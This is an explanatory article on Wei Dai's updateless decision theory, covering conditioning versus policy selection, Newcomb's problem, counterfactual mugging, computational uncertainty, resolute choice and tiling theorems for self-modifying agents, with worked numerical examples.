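# Updateless decision theory and the problem of computational uncertainty

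## What must a reader know before meeting updateless decision theory?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice proposed in 2009 by the computer engineer Wei Dai on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. Under most theories of choice, an agent revises its beliefs in light of what it observes and then takes the action that looks best. Under UDT, the agent still uses its observations to identify its situation, but it judges its options by the probabilities it held before making those observations. The two approaches mostly lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when someone else responds to what the agent would do, such as a rival who can foresee its choices. Dai pointed out from the beginning that UDT has a gap. To apply it, an agent must estimate the results of calculations it has not carried out, and standard probability theory does not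 allow for that kind of uncertainty.

### Expected utility, evidence and policies

Decision theorists describe a choice by the acts open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and the utility of each outcome, which is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the standard rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the rule with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether the result will be a pass or a fail, but this mistakenly holds the result fixed while varying the act. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to the case. Passing has a utility of 1 with study and 5 without,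 and failing has a utility of −8 with study and −2 without. The student has a 90% chance of passing after studying and a 20% chance otherwise. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the rule favors studying.

The probabilities an agent starts with, before it takes any observation into account, are its prior. Conditioning is the usual way to revise them. After observing E, the agent replaces its probability for a hypothesis H with

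P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one two-headed. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once, shows the agent the result and offers a bet: the agent wins $6 if the coin is two-headed and loses $6 if it is fair. Each coin has a prior probability of 1/2, so under the prior the bet is worth nothing on average. Heads has a prior probability of 3/4, since the two-headed coin contributes 1/2 and the fair coin 1/4. If the agent sees heads, its probability for the two-headed coin rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, and the bet is worth 2/3 × $6 − 1/3 × $6 = $2. If it sees tails, the coin must be fair and the bet is a sure loss. An agent that conditions on the result will therefore bet after heads and decline after tails.

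The agent could also have chosen a policy before the toss. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define a policy as a function from observations to actions, counting the agent's memories as part of the observation. With two possible observations and two possible actions, the agent has four policies. Under the prior, always betting and never betting both have an expected value of $0. Betting only after tails loses $1.50 on average (1/4 × $6). Betting only after heads gains $1.50 on average (1/2 × $6 − 1/4 × $6), so it is the best policy.

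So both procedures recommend the same behaviour here, because the prior value of a policy is a sum with one part for each observation, and what the agent does after tails does not affect the part for heads. The agent can therefore find the best action for each part separately, which is what conditioning does. The argument fails if somebody pays the agent after heads according to what it would have done after tails. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it had conditioned on its observations, but an agent that conditions cannot always behave as if it had selected a policy. Choosing by revised probabilities is called "updateful", and choosing by the prior is called "updateless".

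### Newcomb's problem

The exam example leaves open what "the probability of a state if the agent performs an act" means. The two leading theories of choice answer differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, so that an act scores well if learning of it would be good news:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S), summed over the states S.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. In the version that Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972, the formula is

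EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S),

where "A > S" stands for "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case". Other versions of CDT avoid such conditionals, but they give the same advice in the standard cases.

The theories agree about the student, because studying both indicates and causes a pass. They disagree about a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick presented to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all this.

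| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schwarz assumes that the agent is 95% confident in the forecast. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is then 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. CDT treats the forecast as fixed, because it was made in the past and no choice can alter it. If the agent gives probability q to the million being there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so CDT recommends taking both.

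Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching agreement. Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Defenders of two-boxing reply that those people are rich because of the options they were given, not because they took one box, just as flying business class does not make passengers rich. They also imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise taking both. UDT recommends one-boxing on different grounds, but it does not depend on this problem alone, so a reader who finds two-boxing obvious can still follow what comes next.

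A predictor makes its forecast before the agent chooses, and it cannot change the contents of a box at the moment of choice. In Schwarz's version, a demon scanned the agent's brain the night before. Soares and Fallenstein use a researcher who has read an artificial agent's source code, and they also consider an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself. The forecast matches the choice because both depend on how the agent makes decisions, so nothing has to influence the past.

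A predictor does not have to be perfect. With Newcomb's payoffs, EDT recommends taking one box once the agent's confidence in the forecast exceeds 50.05%. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with programmers who can foresee an agent's behaviour 90% of the time. A predictor can also work out what an agent would do in a situation that never arises, which is the ability that matters most for UDT.

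### Wanting to be bound

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it now wants to bind itself to an act that it will later refuse, even though its values have not changed. A CDT agent is in this position on the evening before the demon scans its brain. Its intentions can still affect the forecast then, so it calculates, by causal reasoning, that a binding promise to take one box would raise its expected winnings from $51,000 to $950,000. It would pay up to $899,000 for a way to make the promise. If it can't find one, it will take both boxes the next day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one box when the time comes.

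EDT runs into similar trouble once the agent can look inside the opaque box. In one of Schwarz's exercises, the demon threatens to reveal the box's contents unless the agent pays £100,000, and the reader is asked why EDT says to pay. An EDT agent that has seen the million takes both boxes, because the million is now certain and the other box adds a thousand. It also takes both if it has seen that the opaque box is empty. Before looking, the agent can foresee that it would take both boxes, and it knows that agents who do so mostly find the opaque one empty. Provided the forecast remains 95% reliable, it does better to pay to keep the contents hidden and then take only the opaque box. It would do better still to commit itself, for free, to taking only that box whatever it sees. The agent expects to end up poorer because it conditions on accurate information and then acts as EDT recommends.

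Philosophers dispute whether such cases count against a theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault when the agents it ruins would have been safe had they been able to bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham replied that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it. UDT starts from the opposite view to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's. It holds that an agent should not need to bind itself, because it should do what it would have bound itself to do.

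### Coins and digits of pi

In the examples so far, the agent lacks some fact about the world, such as which coin came out of the bag or what a box contains, and can learn it only by observation. An agent can also be uncertain about facts that it could calculate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so an agent that knows the definition can calculate it without any new observations. Until it does, it has no reason to prefer one of the ten digits over another, so a probability of 1/10 seems sensible.

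Computational uncertainty is not knowing the result of a fully specified computation because one has not carried it out. Older texts call it logical uncertainty, which Demski and Garrabrant define in *Embedded Agency* (2019) as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Demski and colleagues have since come to prefer "computational". How long the uncertainty lasts depends on the agent's resources. A computer can produce the 87,653rd digit of pi in a moment, but the 10^100th digit, an example from Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), lies far beyond any that people have calculated. In most real decisions, an agent is unsure both of the facts and of what they imply.

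Standard probability theory does not permit the answer 1/10, even though a sensible person would use that probability to bet. Its rules give every logical truth probability 1 and require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An agent that is certain of the definition of pi must therefore be certain of everything that follows from it. This means the agent must assign "the digit is a 7" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

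This result assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The assumption does little harm in a problem about two coins in a bag, where the consequences are easy to work out. With the digit of pi, however, it removes the uncertainty the agent needs to reason about. Conditioning does not solve this problem. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for conditioning, covers how to use observations to revise beliefs about physical events. It does not determine what probability to give a mathematical claim before anyone has proved or refuted it.

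This problem matters to decision theory as well as mathematics, because a decision is also the result of a computation. An agent that knew every consequence of its own design would already know what it was going to do, so it would have nothing to deliberate about. A predictor's forecast is also the result of a computation, which the agent usually has to estimate without being able to run the computation.

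### Where the theory came from

Dai had been working towards these ideas for some years. The *Timeline of decision theory* lists a mailing-list message from March 2006 that Dai later called a "proto-UDT". The theory took shape on LessWrong in under a year. On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment in which a predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On one outcome, Omega asks the agent for $100. On the other, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it cannot commit in advance to paying.

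Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed on 13 August 2009. Dai wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong, seemed unlikely to publish a related proposal, timeless decision theory, any time soon. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. In the post, the reader imagines being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and a record of its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. The algorithm is not logically omniscient, so it cannot be certain what follows from its output. Dai called how to handle this uncertainty an open problem and, for the time being, assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow supply the missing beliefs. Dai also called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a "temporary placeholder".

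On 18 February 2010 Dai published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. Under the original theory, now known as UDT 1.0, an agent picks the best action for the observation it has made. Dai had found cases in which such an agent fails to coordinate with itself across different observations. Under the corrected theory, UDT 1.1, the agent picks the best policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation, and then takes the action assigned to the observation it has made. In both versions, the agent evaluates its options using the prior.

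## What does updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes S for the agent's program, X for its input (the record of its memories and sensory data) and Y for its output (its decision). Running S would show what S does, but that doesn't help someone who is still working out what S should be. Dai therefore asks what would follow if S returned Y rather than some other output, Z, on input X.

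### The agent and the world as programs

The most direct consequence is that any program that calls S with input X receives Y. The agent can work out what difference its choice makes by tracing how such a program runs from that point. Other consequences are less direct, because a program might instead contain a differently written subroutine that always returns the same outputs as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. What S returns determines what either subroutine returns, although nothing passes between them and S. UDT handles predictors and copies this way. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is the output of a computation that matches the agent's own, so the agent counts the forecast among the consequences of its choice, even though the forecast came first.

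Dai treats the physical world as one more program that contains S. An agent that does not know which world it lives in has a list of candidate programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. As far as the agent knows, each program could run in various ways, and a full record of one run is an execution history. The agent's utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories, one for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, the function splits into a utility for each program's history and a weight for each program, and the weights serve as the agent's prior over possible worlds. Dai called translating ordinary preferences faithfully into preferences about programs a second major open problem, alongside mathematical uncertainty.

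To choose an output, the agent needs to know how the programs would run if S returned that output. It usually cannot find out by running them, since a program may be as large as a universe and contains S itself. Dai instead proposed a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", that takes a possible output and returns a probability for each combination of histories, but did not explain how it would arrive at these probabilities.

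McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions of the theory as formulas. In UDT 1.0, the expected utility of returning output Y on input X is

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, h) × U(h), summed over all combinations of histories h.

Here U(h) is the utility of the combination h. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, h) is the probability it gives to the programs running as h describes if S returns Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The agent calculates the sum for every possible output and returns the one with the highest sum.

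UDT 1.1 applies the same calculation to complete policies. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h), summed over all h,

where M(f, h) is the probability that the programs run as h describes if S follows f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, without looking at its input, and then returns whatever output f* assigns to X. As long as it remembers f*, it never has to calculate another expected utility.

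M represents the agent's computational uncertainty. Different programs on the list represent different ways the world might be, while different histories of one program represent different results that a single computation might have. Two programs can model a fair coin, one for heads and one for tails, each with a weight of 1/2. A bet on an uncomputed digit of pi needs only one program. That program can run in only one way, so M has to represent all of the agent's uncertainty about the run.

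The formulas place almost no limits on the mathematical intuition M. McAllister notes that UDT does not specify how much of the programs' source code M can read. Since M's probabilities only have to add up to 1, a suitable choice of M can make almost any output look best. UDT therefore yields a definite recommendation only once someone has supplied M. In the standard examples, the person setting the problem supplies M by hand, and the cases are simple enough for a reader to see what each choice would lead to.

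### Observing without updating

Demski and colleagues use more compact formulas, which fold the weights and the mathematical intuition into a single prior, p:

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = argmax over actions a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax over policies π of E_p(u | π* = π)

The agent's own policy is π*, and π*(o) is the action it assigns to observation o. E_p is the expected value under the prior, u is utility, and "argmax" selects the option with the highest value. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes UDT 1.0 as EDT with the observations dropped. An EDT agent conditions on "I have observed o and I do a", while a UDT 1.0 agent conditions on "my policy assigns a to o", which can be true even if o never happens. Both definitions are circular, since π* appears on each side. Demski and colleagues resolve this with a known technique for writing programs that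 refer to their own source code.

A UDT agent still uses what it observes. Some programs never call S with input X, and their histories do not otherwise depend on what S returns for X. These programs add the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so the agent can ignore them. The agent also does not need to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, because that would multiply the value of every option by the same factor. In the example of the two coins in a bag, betting after heads was worth $2 with conditioning and $1.50 by the prior, which is $2 multiplied by 3/4, the prior probability of heads.

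Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent must give a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. The world program can run through any of the 10! (about 3.6 million) possible orders, and the agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions with the highest average score over all of them.

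The prediction after a single red ball affects the score only in orders that begin with a red ball, because the other orders never call S with that record of draws. Among the orders that begin with a red ball, 4/9 have another red ball next, and predicting 4/9 gives the highest average score. The same argument works for every record of draws, so the best function always returns the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. An agent would reach the same prediction by conditioning.

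### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the world in which the coin landed the other way does make a difference. Dai modelled the game, with the stakes in Nesov's original post, as a program that starts from the result of the coin toss. With the smaller stakes that Demski and colleagues use, the program runs S on the input "heads" if the coin lands heads, and takes $10 from the agent if S pays. If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's procedure for predicting what S would return on the input "heads", and gives the agent $100 if the procedure predicts that S would pay. The coin is fair, so each run has a weight of 1/2.

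An agent that receives the input "heads" has two outputs to compare. If S refuses, no money changes hands in either run. If S pays, the agent loses $10 in one run and gains $100 in the other, so paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45.

UDT therefore recommends paying, even though the agent knows the coin landed heads and it will never receive the $100. CDT and EDT agents condition on heads, compare a loss of $10 with no loss, and refuse. Demski and colleagues liken the UDT agent to a utilitarian who maximizes the total welfare of its possible selves.

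The figure of $45 assumes that Omega is never wrong. If Omega can be wrong, the agent has to estimate how closely Omega's prediction follows the agent's output. Suppose the agent thinks Omega will predict payment with probability r if S pays and s if S refuses. Paying is then worth −$5 + $50r and refusing is worth $50s, so the agent should pay if r exceeds s by more than 0.1. This means it should pay even if Omega is right only 56% of the time in both cases. At the stakes in Nesov's original post, $100 against $10,000, the agent should pay if r exceeds s by more than 0.01.

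The theories also differ over when an agent would commit to paying. According to the LessWrong entry, an EDT agent will commit at any time before it learns how the coin landed, provided it thinks its decision is strongly correlated with Omega's prediction. A CDT agent will commit only before Omega examines it. After that, a commitment can't affect the information Omega already has, so the CDT agent refuses even if nobody has seen the coin yet. A UDT agent pays without a prior commitment.

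Whether paying is best can depend on what else the agent's prior includes. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, readers discussed a second predictor, No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise, and No-mega's reward is $100. Before the box opens, a policy of paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − n) and a policy of refusing is worth $100 × n, so paying is better if n is less than 9/29, or about 31%. If n was 40% and Omega steps out, the agent can see that No-mega is not there, but under UDT it still refuses to pay, because refusing was the better policy by its prior.

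### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The small box always holds $1,000. If the forecast is 95% reliable, the agent's four policies compare as follows.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected winnings |
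|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 95% | $950,050 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 95% | $950,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 5% | $51,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 5% | $50,050 |

The best policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. UDT 1.1 picks this policy directly. UDT 1.0 gives the same advice because, by the prior, taking one box on seeing the million is worth at least $950,000 and taking both is worth at most $51,000, whatever the agent would do on seeing an empty box. An agent that follows UDT therefore leaves $1,000 behind when it sees $1,001,000 in the two boxes. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, as would Schwarz, who discusses this case in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT. Schwarz considers this rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000.

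The table assumes that the forecast depends on what S would return. If the world program instead set the contents of the large box to a fixed amount, the same calculation would favor taking both boxes, since this would add $1,000 whatever the amount. UDT avoids that result only if the mathematical intuition captures the link between the predictor's computation and S.

### Choosing an action or a whole policy

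UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree in all these cases. Demski and colleagues distinguish them with a case in which the agent has to coordinate with itself. Someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

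A UDT 1.0 agent treats "first time" and "second time" as different observations, so it chooses an action for one and has to guess what it does on the other. Let q be its probability that its other choice is green. Pressing green is worth $10 × q and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is less than 1/3. If q is less than 1/3 on both occasions, the agent presses red twice and collects $5, and its expectation that the other choice would be red is correct. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent would also press green if it could not tell the two occasions apart, because a single choice would then cover both.

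This calculation treats the two choices as independent. A UDT 1.0 agent that expected its choices to match would press green, but building that expectation into its mathematical intuition does not work in general. The case that led Dai to revise the theory in 2010 shows why. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose option A or option B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

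If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both options look equally good, and it has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first option on the list. Copy 2 reasons the same way and takes the same option, so both get nothing. Under UDT 1.1, each copy considers the four possible policies and finds that the two under which the copies choose differently tie for best. Because the copies run the same program, they break this tie the same way and settle on the same policy, so one picks A and the other picks B.

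A comment on Dai's original post had already suggested something similar. The agent would imagine that its creator had unlimited time and computing power to write a table listing the best output for every possible input. It would then return the entry for the input it had received.

The drawback of UDT 1.1 is that the agent has to choose among so many policies. An agent with two actions and 20 possible observations has more than a million, and each further observation doubles the number. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible to build powerful agents that select every response in one big computation. They expect that powerful agents will have to do some new thinking when a situation arises, so UDT 1.0 seems to them the more promising starting point, despite its coordination problem.

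A UDT 1.0 agent, however, needs beliefs about what it does in other situations, such as the probability q in the button case. As the LessWrong entry explains, the agent cannot look up its actions, because the calculation is meant to find them. It does have some idea of them, just as people know that they are unlikely to walk into a wall. These beliefs are about the output of a program that the agent has not finished running, so they are another form of computational uncertainty.

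### When UDT agrees with updating

Demski and colleagues also describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent gets evidence about the coin's bias. Every possible bias is equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch several demonstration flips before the flip that counts. The best policy depends on how Omega decides whether to pay after tails.

Omega might consider what the agent would have done on heads after seeing exactly these demonstration flips. In that case, each possible sequence of flips is a separate game. If c is the chance of heads given those flips, a policy of paying after that sequence is worth −$10 × c + $100 × (1 − c), which is positive when c is less than 10/11. Because every bias was equally likely at the start, a run of k heads makes the chance of another head (k + 1)/(k + 2). The agent should therefore pay after eight heads in a row, when c is 9/10. It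 is indifferent after nine and should refuse after ten. An agent that updates on the demonstration flips but not on the flip that counts would make the same choices.

Alternatively, Omega might ignore the demonstration. After tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the sequences the agent might have seen. A policy of paying after ten heads in a row would then raise the agent's chance of a reward after every sequence, including those with many tails. The prior probability of tails on the final flip is 1/2. Per unit of prior probability of seeing ten heads, the policy gains 0.5 × $100 = $50 in expected reward and costs $10 × c, which can't be more than $10. The agent should therefore pay no matter what the demonstration showed. Demski and colleagues describe this as treating the final flip as if the coin were fair. The evidence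 still affects the expected cost, but at these stakes it can't change the decision.

A general formula shows when UDT and updating agree. Let φ be a statement about the agent's policy, such as "I pay on heads". Its expected utility splits into branches, one for each observation o:

E_p(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E_p(u | φ, o).

Suppose φ concerns only what the agent does after one particular observation. If φ makes no real difference to the probabilities of the branches or to the expected utility in the other branches, the agent only has to maximize expected utility in the branch it is in, as an updating agent does. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging, where the agent's response to heads affects its utility in the tails branch, and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where its response to a full box affects the probability that it will see one.

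### What the theory takes for granted

UDT starts from a prior but has no rule for choosing one. In the original post, Dai suggested that a general version of the theory should by default cover every mathematical structure, in line with Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all such structures exist physically. If they all exist, the weights in the utility function must express how much the agent cares about what happens in each structure, rather than the probability that the structure is real. Dai acknowledged that such an agent would need ways to handle uncertainty in every area of mathematics and to turn vague human preferences into precise ones.

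*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists problems that, as far as Dai knew, had no definitive solution. One is how people should reason about whether their decisions are linked to other people's. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so whether its decision is linked to someone else's is a well-defined mathematical problem, even if it is too hard to solve. People do not have their own source code, so someone who wonders whether a stranger thinks enough like them for their choices to be linked has no such problem to work on.

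UDT also assumes that an agent has no indexical values, which are values that depend on who the agent is or what time it is. Its utility function takes complete histories of the world as input, so it has no place for "me" or "now". For example, suppose a person values a reward in proportion to its size divided by its delay. They are indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks. If both rewards are a year further away, they find the $200 almost twice as attractive. Their preference between the same two payments changes as time passes, so they may want to bind themselves now to a choice they will later regret.

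Selfishness can have the same effect when an agent expects someone to copy it. Suppose that copy 1 will be able to give up $10 so that copy 2 receives $100. Before the copying, a selfish agent that thinks it is equally likely to become either copy values this exchange at $45 and would like to commit to it. Once it learns that it is copy 1, it wants to keep the $10. A utility function that counts both copies' money avoids the conflict, even if it gives one copy more weight, as long as the weights do not depend on which copy is evaluating. Dai complains that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values only by implicitly assuming that the agent has none, whereas humans do seem to have them.

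If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, an agent that hears "heads" could be either the original or the simulation. The LessWrong entry points out that CDT and EDT agents that take this possibility seriously can reach the same conclusion as UDT. If such an agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and cares about the original's money, it expects paying to cost $10 in one case and bring in $100 in the other, for an average gain of $45 again.

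Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which of several possible copies or observers one is, and philosophers disagree about how to assign the probabilities. UDT doesn't use these probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether there will be one copy of an agent (heads) or two (tails). Each copy can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. An updating agent would ask how likely tails is, given that it exists as one of the copies. Some philosophers would answer 1/2 and others 2/3. A UDT agent keeps the prior probability of 1/2 and considers what would happen under a policy of buying. One copy would lose 60 cents if the coin landed heads, and two copies would gain 40 cents each if it landed tails.

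If the agent values the total amount of money its copies have, buying is worth 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.10, so it buys. It would pay up to 67 cents, as if it believed tails had a probability of 2/3. If it values the average amount per copy, buying is worth 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × $0.40 = −$0.10, so it declines. It would pay up to 50 cents, as if it believed the probability were 1/2. Under UDT, a disagreement about probabilities becomes a difference in preferences. Dai thinks this seems to sidestep the problem, but asks whether it is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from.

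## Why follow a plan that no longer looks best?

An agent that pays Omega $10 after the coin has landed heads knows it will get nothing in return. The argument for paying is that before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. Even a CDT or EDT agent would bind itself to pay if it could do so early enough, but binding helps such agents only because they expect to refuse when asked. An agent that would pay without being bound has the same expected value and does not need a contract or device to enforce its policy.

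The result of the toss does not show that the plan was a mistake, because the agent knew that heads was possible and the $45 already accounts for the $10 loss. The agent would also have to foresee the game to make a binding promise, but Omega describes it only after the toss. According to Demski and colleagues, the idea behind UDT is that the agent does what it would have wanted to commit to, had it considered that it might end up in this situation. One of their examples is a threat of retaliation. A state that is certain to strike back may never have to. But striking back would also harm the state itself, so a state following CDT or EDT would not do it once attacked, and an enemy that can foresee this has no reason to be deterred.

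So far the argument shows only that being disposed to hand over the money is useful. Concluding that handing it over is rational takes a further step, which philosophers were debating long before anyone proposed UDT.

### Resolute choice

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers an agent $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If the agent had the intention, the billionaire pays in the morning, and the agent can keep the money without drinking the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking would only make the agent ill. An agent that foresees this will find it hard to form the intention, and so misses the million.

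David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that drinking the toxin is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that they hold that a rational agent acts on the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, even when a different act would serve them better at the time. Philosophers still disagree about this, and some find the advice to drink the toxin so implausible that they count it against the view.

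McClennen calls sticking to such a plan resolute choice. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, illustrates it with an agent that can take outcome B now, or move on and choose later between A and C. The agent likes A best and C least at first, but will prefer C to A once only those two remain. A "myopic" agent passes up B to get A, but ends up choosing C. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this and settles for B. A resolute agent passes up B and then chooses A as planned.

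The resolute agent and UDT both give up a principle that McClennen calls separability, which requires an agent at each stage to choose as if it faced the remaining options for the first time. An agent that followed separability would treat Omega's request as a new choice between losing $10 and losing nothing, and would keep its money.

One objection to resolute choice, which McClennen reports in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), is that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so those who try to be resolute will end up behaving like myopic agents. If so, the sophisticated agent has missed nothing, since A was never available to it. The objection has less force against UDT as Dai presented it, because Dai's agent is a program, and a program can return the output that the best policy assigns.

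Verbeek raises a different difficulty, from the philosopher David Velleman. Defenders of resolute choice recommend it because it is successful. But choosing a procedure for its success is itself a rational choice, and the dispute is about how to make rational choices. UDT faces the same problem. It has the highest expected payoff under the prior, but someone who thinks an agent should choose by its current probabilities has no reason to judge it by the prior.

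McClennen also had a different kind of agent in mind. *Connections* (1990), another chapter of the same book, describes resolute choice as a solution for agents who don't evaluate options the way standard expected utility theory requires. A UDT agent, by contrast, maximizes expected utility and has stable preferences. Its plans can stop looking best because somebody else responds to what it would do.

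A resolute agent normally has a plan it adopted earlier, but the agent in counterfactual mugging has none. Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice* comes closer to UDT on this point, arguing that McClennen's model allows an agent to consider what it would have resolved earlier if it had thought about the matter. Under a similar rule, Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent does what it would have bound itself to do given its initial probabilities.

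Gauthier did not go this far. MacIntosh (2022) lists, among the principles behind Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), that it is never rational to act on an intention if the agent expects to end up worse off than if it had never formed the intention. Drinking the toxin is consistent with this principle, since $1 million and a day of illness are better than neither. Paying Omega after heads violates it, because an agent that never intended to pay would still have its $10.

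In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a case that shows why someone might want such a limit. Two people on a desert island can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes disposed to ignore threats, which ought to make threatening pointless. In a momentary lapse, the first person threatens anyway, demanding a coconut, and ignoring the threat will now kill them both. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring it would be rational, but later revised this view. UDT has no such limit, so it recommends ignoring this threat too if lapses are rare enough that ignoring threats was the best policy by the prior.

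### Agents with no reason to change themselves

If an agent does not need to bind itself, it should also have no reason to rewrite itself. A design "tiles" if it gives the agent no reason to replace it with another. Demski and colleagues treat tiling partly as a test of rationality, because a theory that recommends switching to another is in a sense inconsistent. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. For practical reasons, they also want to find out when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place.

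In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But as far as Demski and colleagues know, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT before their March 2025 paper. It contains four, which they call mathematical sketches. The fourth, in an appendix, is an earlier variation on the third.

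In their model, some actions modify the agent by forcing it to respond in a particular way to particular observations. Each of these actions has a harmless double that looks the same from outside, such as a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. For any policy π, the effective policy eff(π) produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness:

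if eff(π1) = eff(π2), then E_p(u | π* = π1) = E_p(u | π* = π2).

The expected utility of a policy depends only on how the agent behaves, not on what goes on inside it. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ rather than Python. Every tiling theorem seems to need some assumption of this kind, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for tiling.

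Let π_m be any policy that involves self-modification. It has the same effective policy as eff(π_m), so by Policy Fairness the two have equal value. For every self-modifying policy there is therefore an equally good policy without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, if the agent hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss, it could rewire itself to pay on heads. Rewiring and then paying is worth $45, and so is pretending to rewire and then paying by choice.

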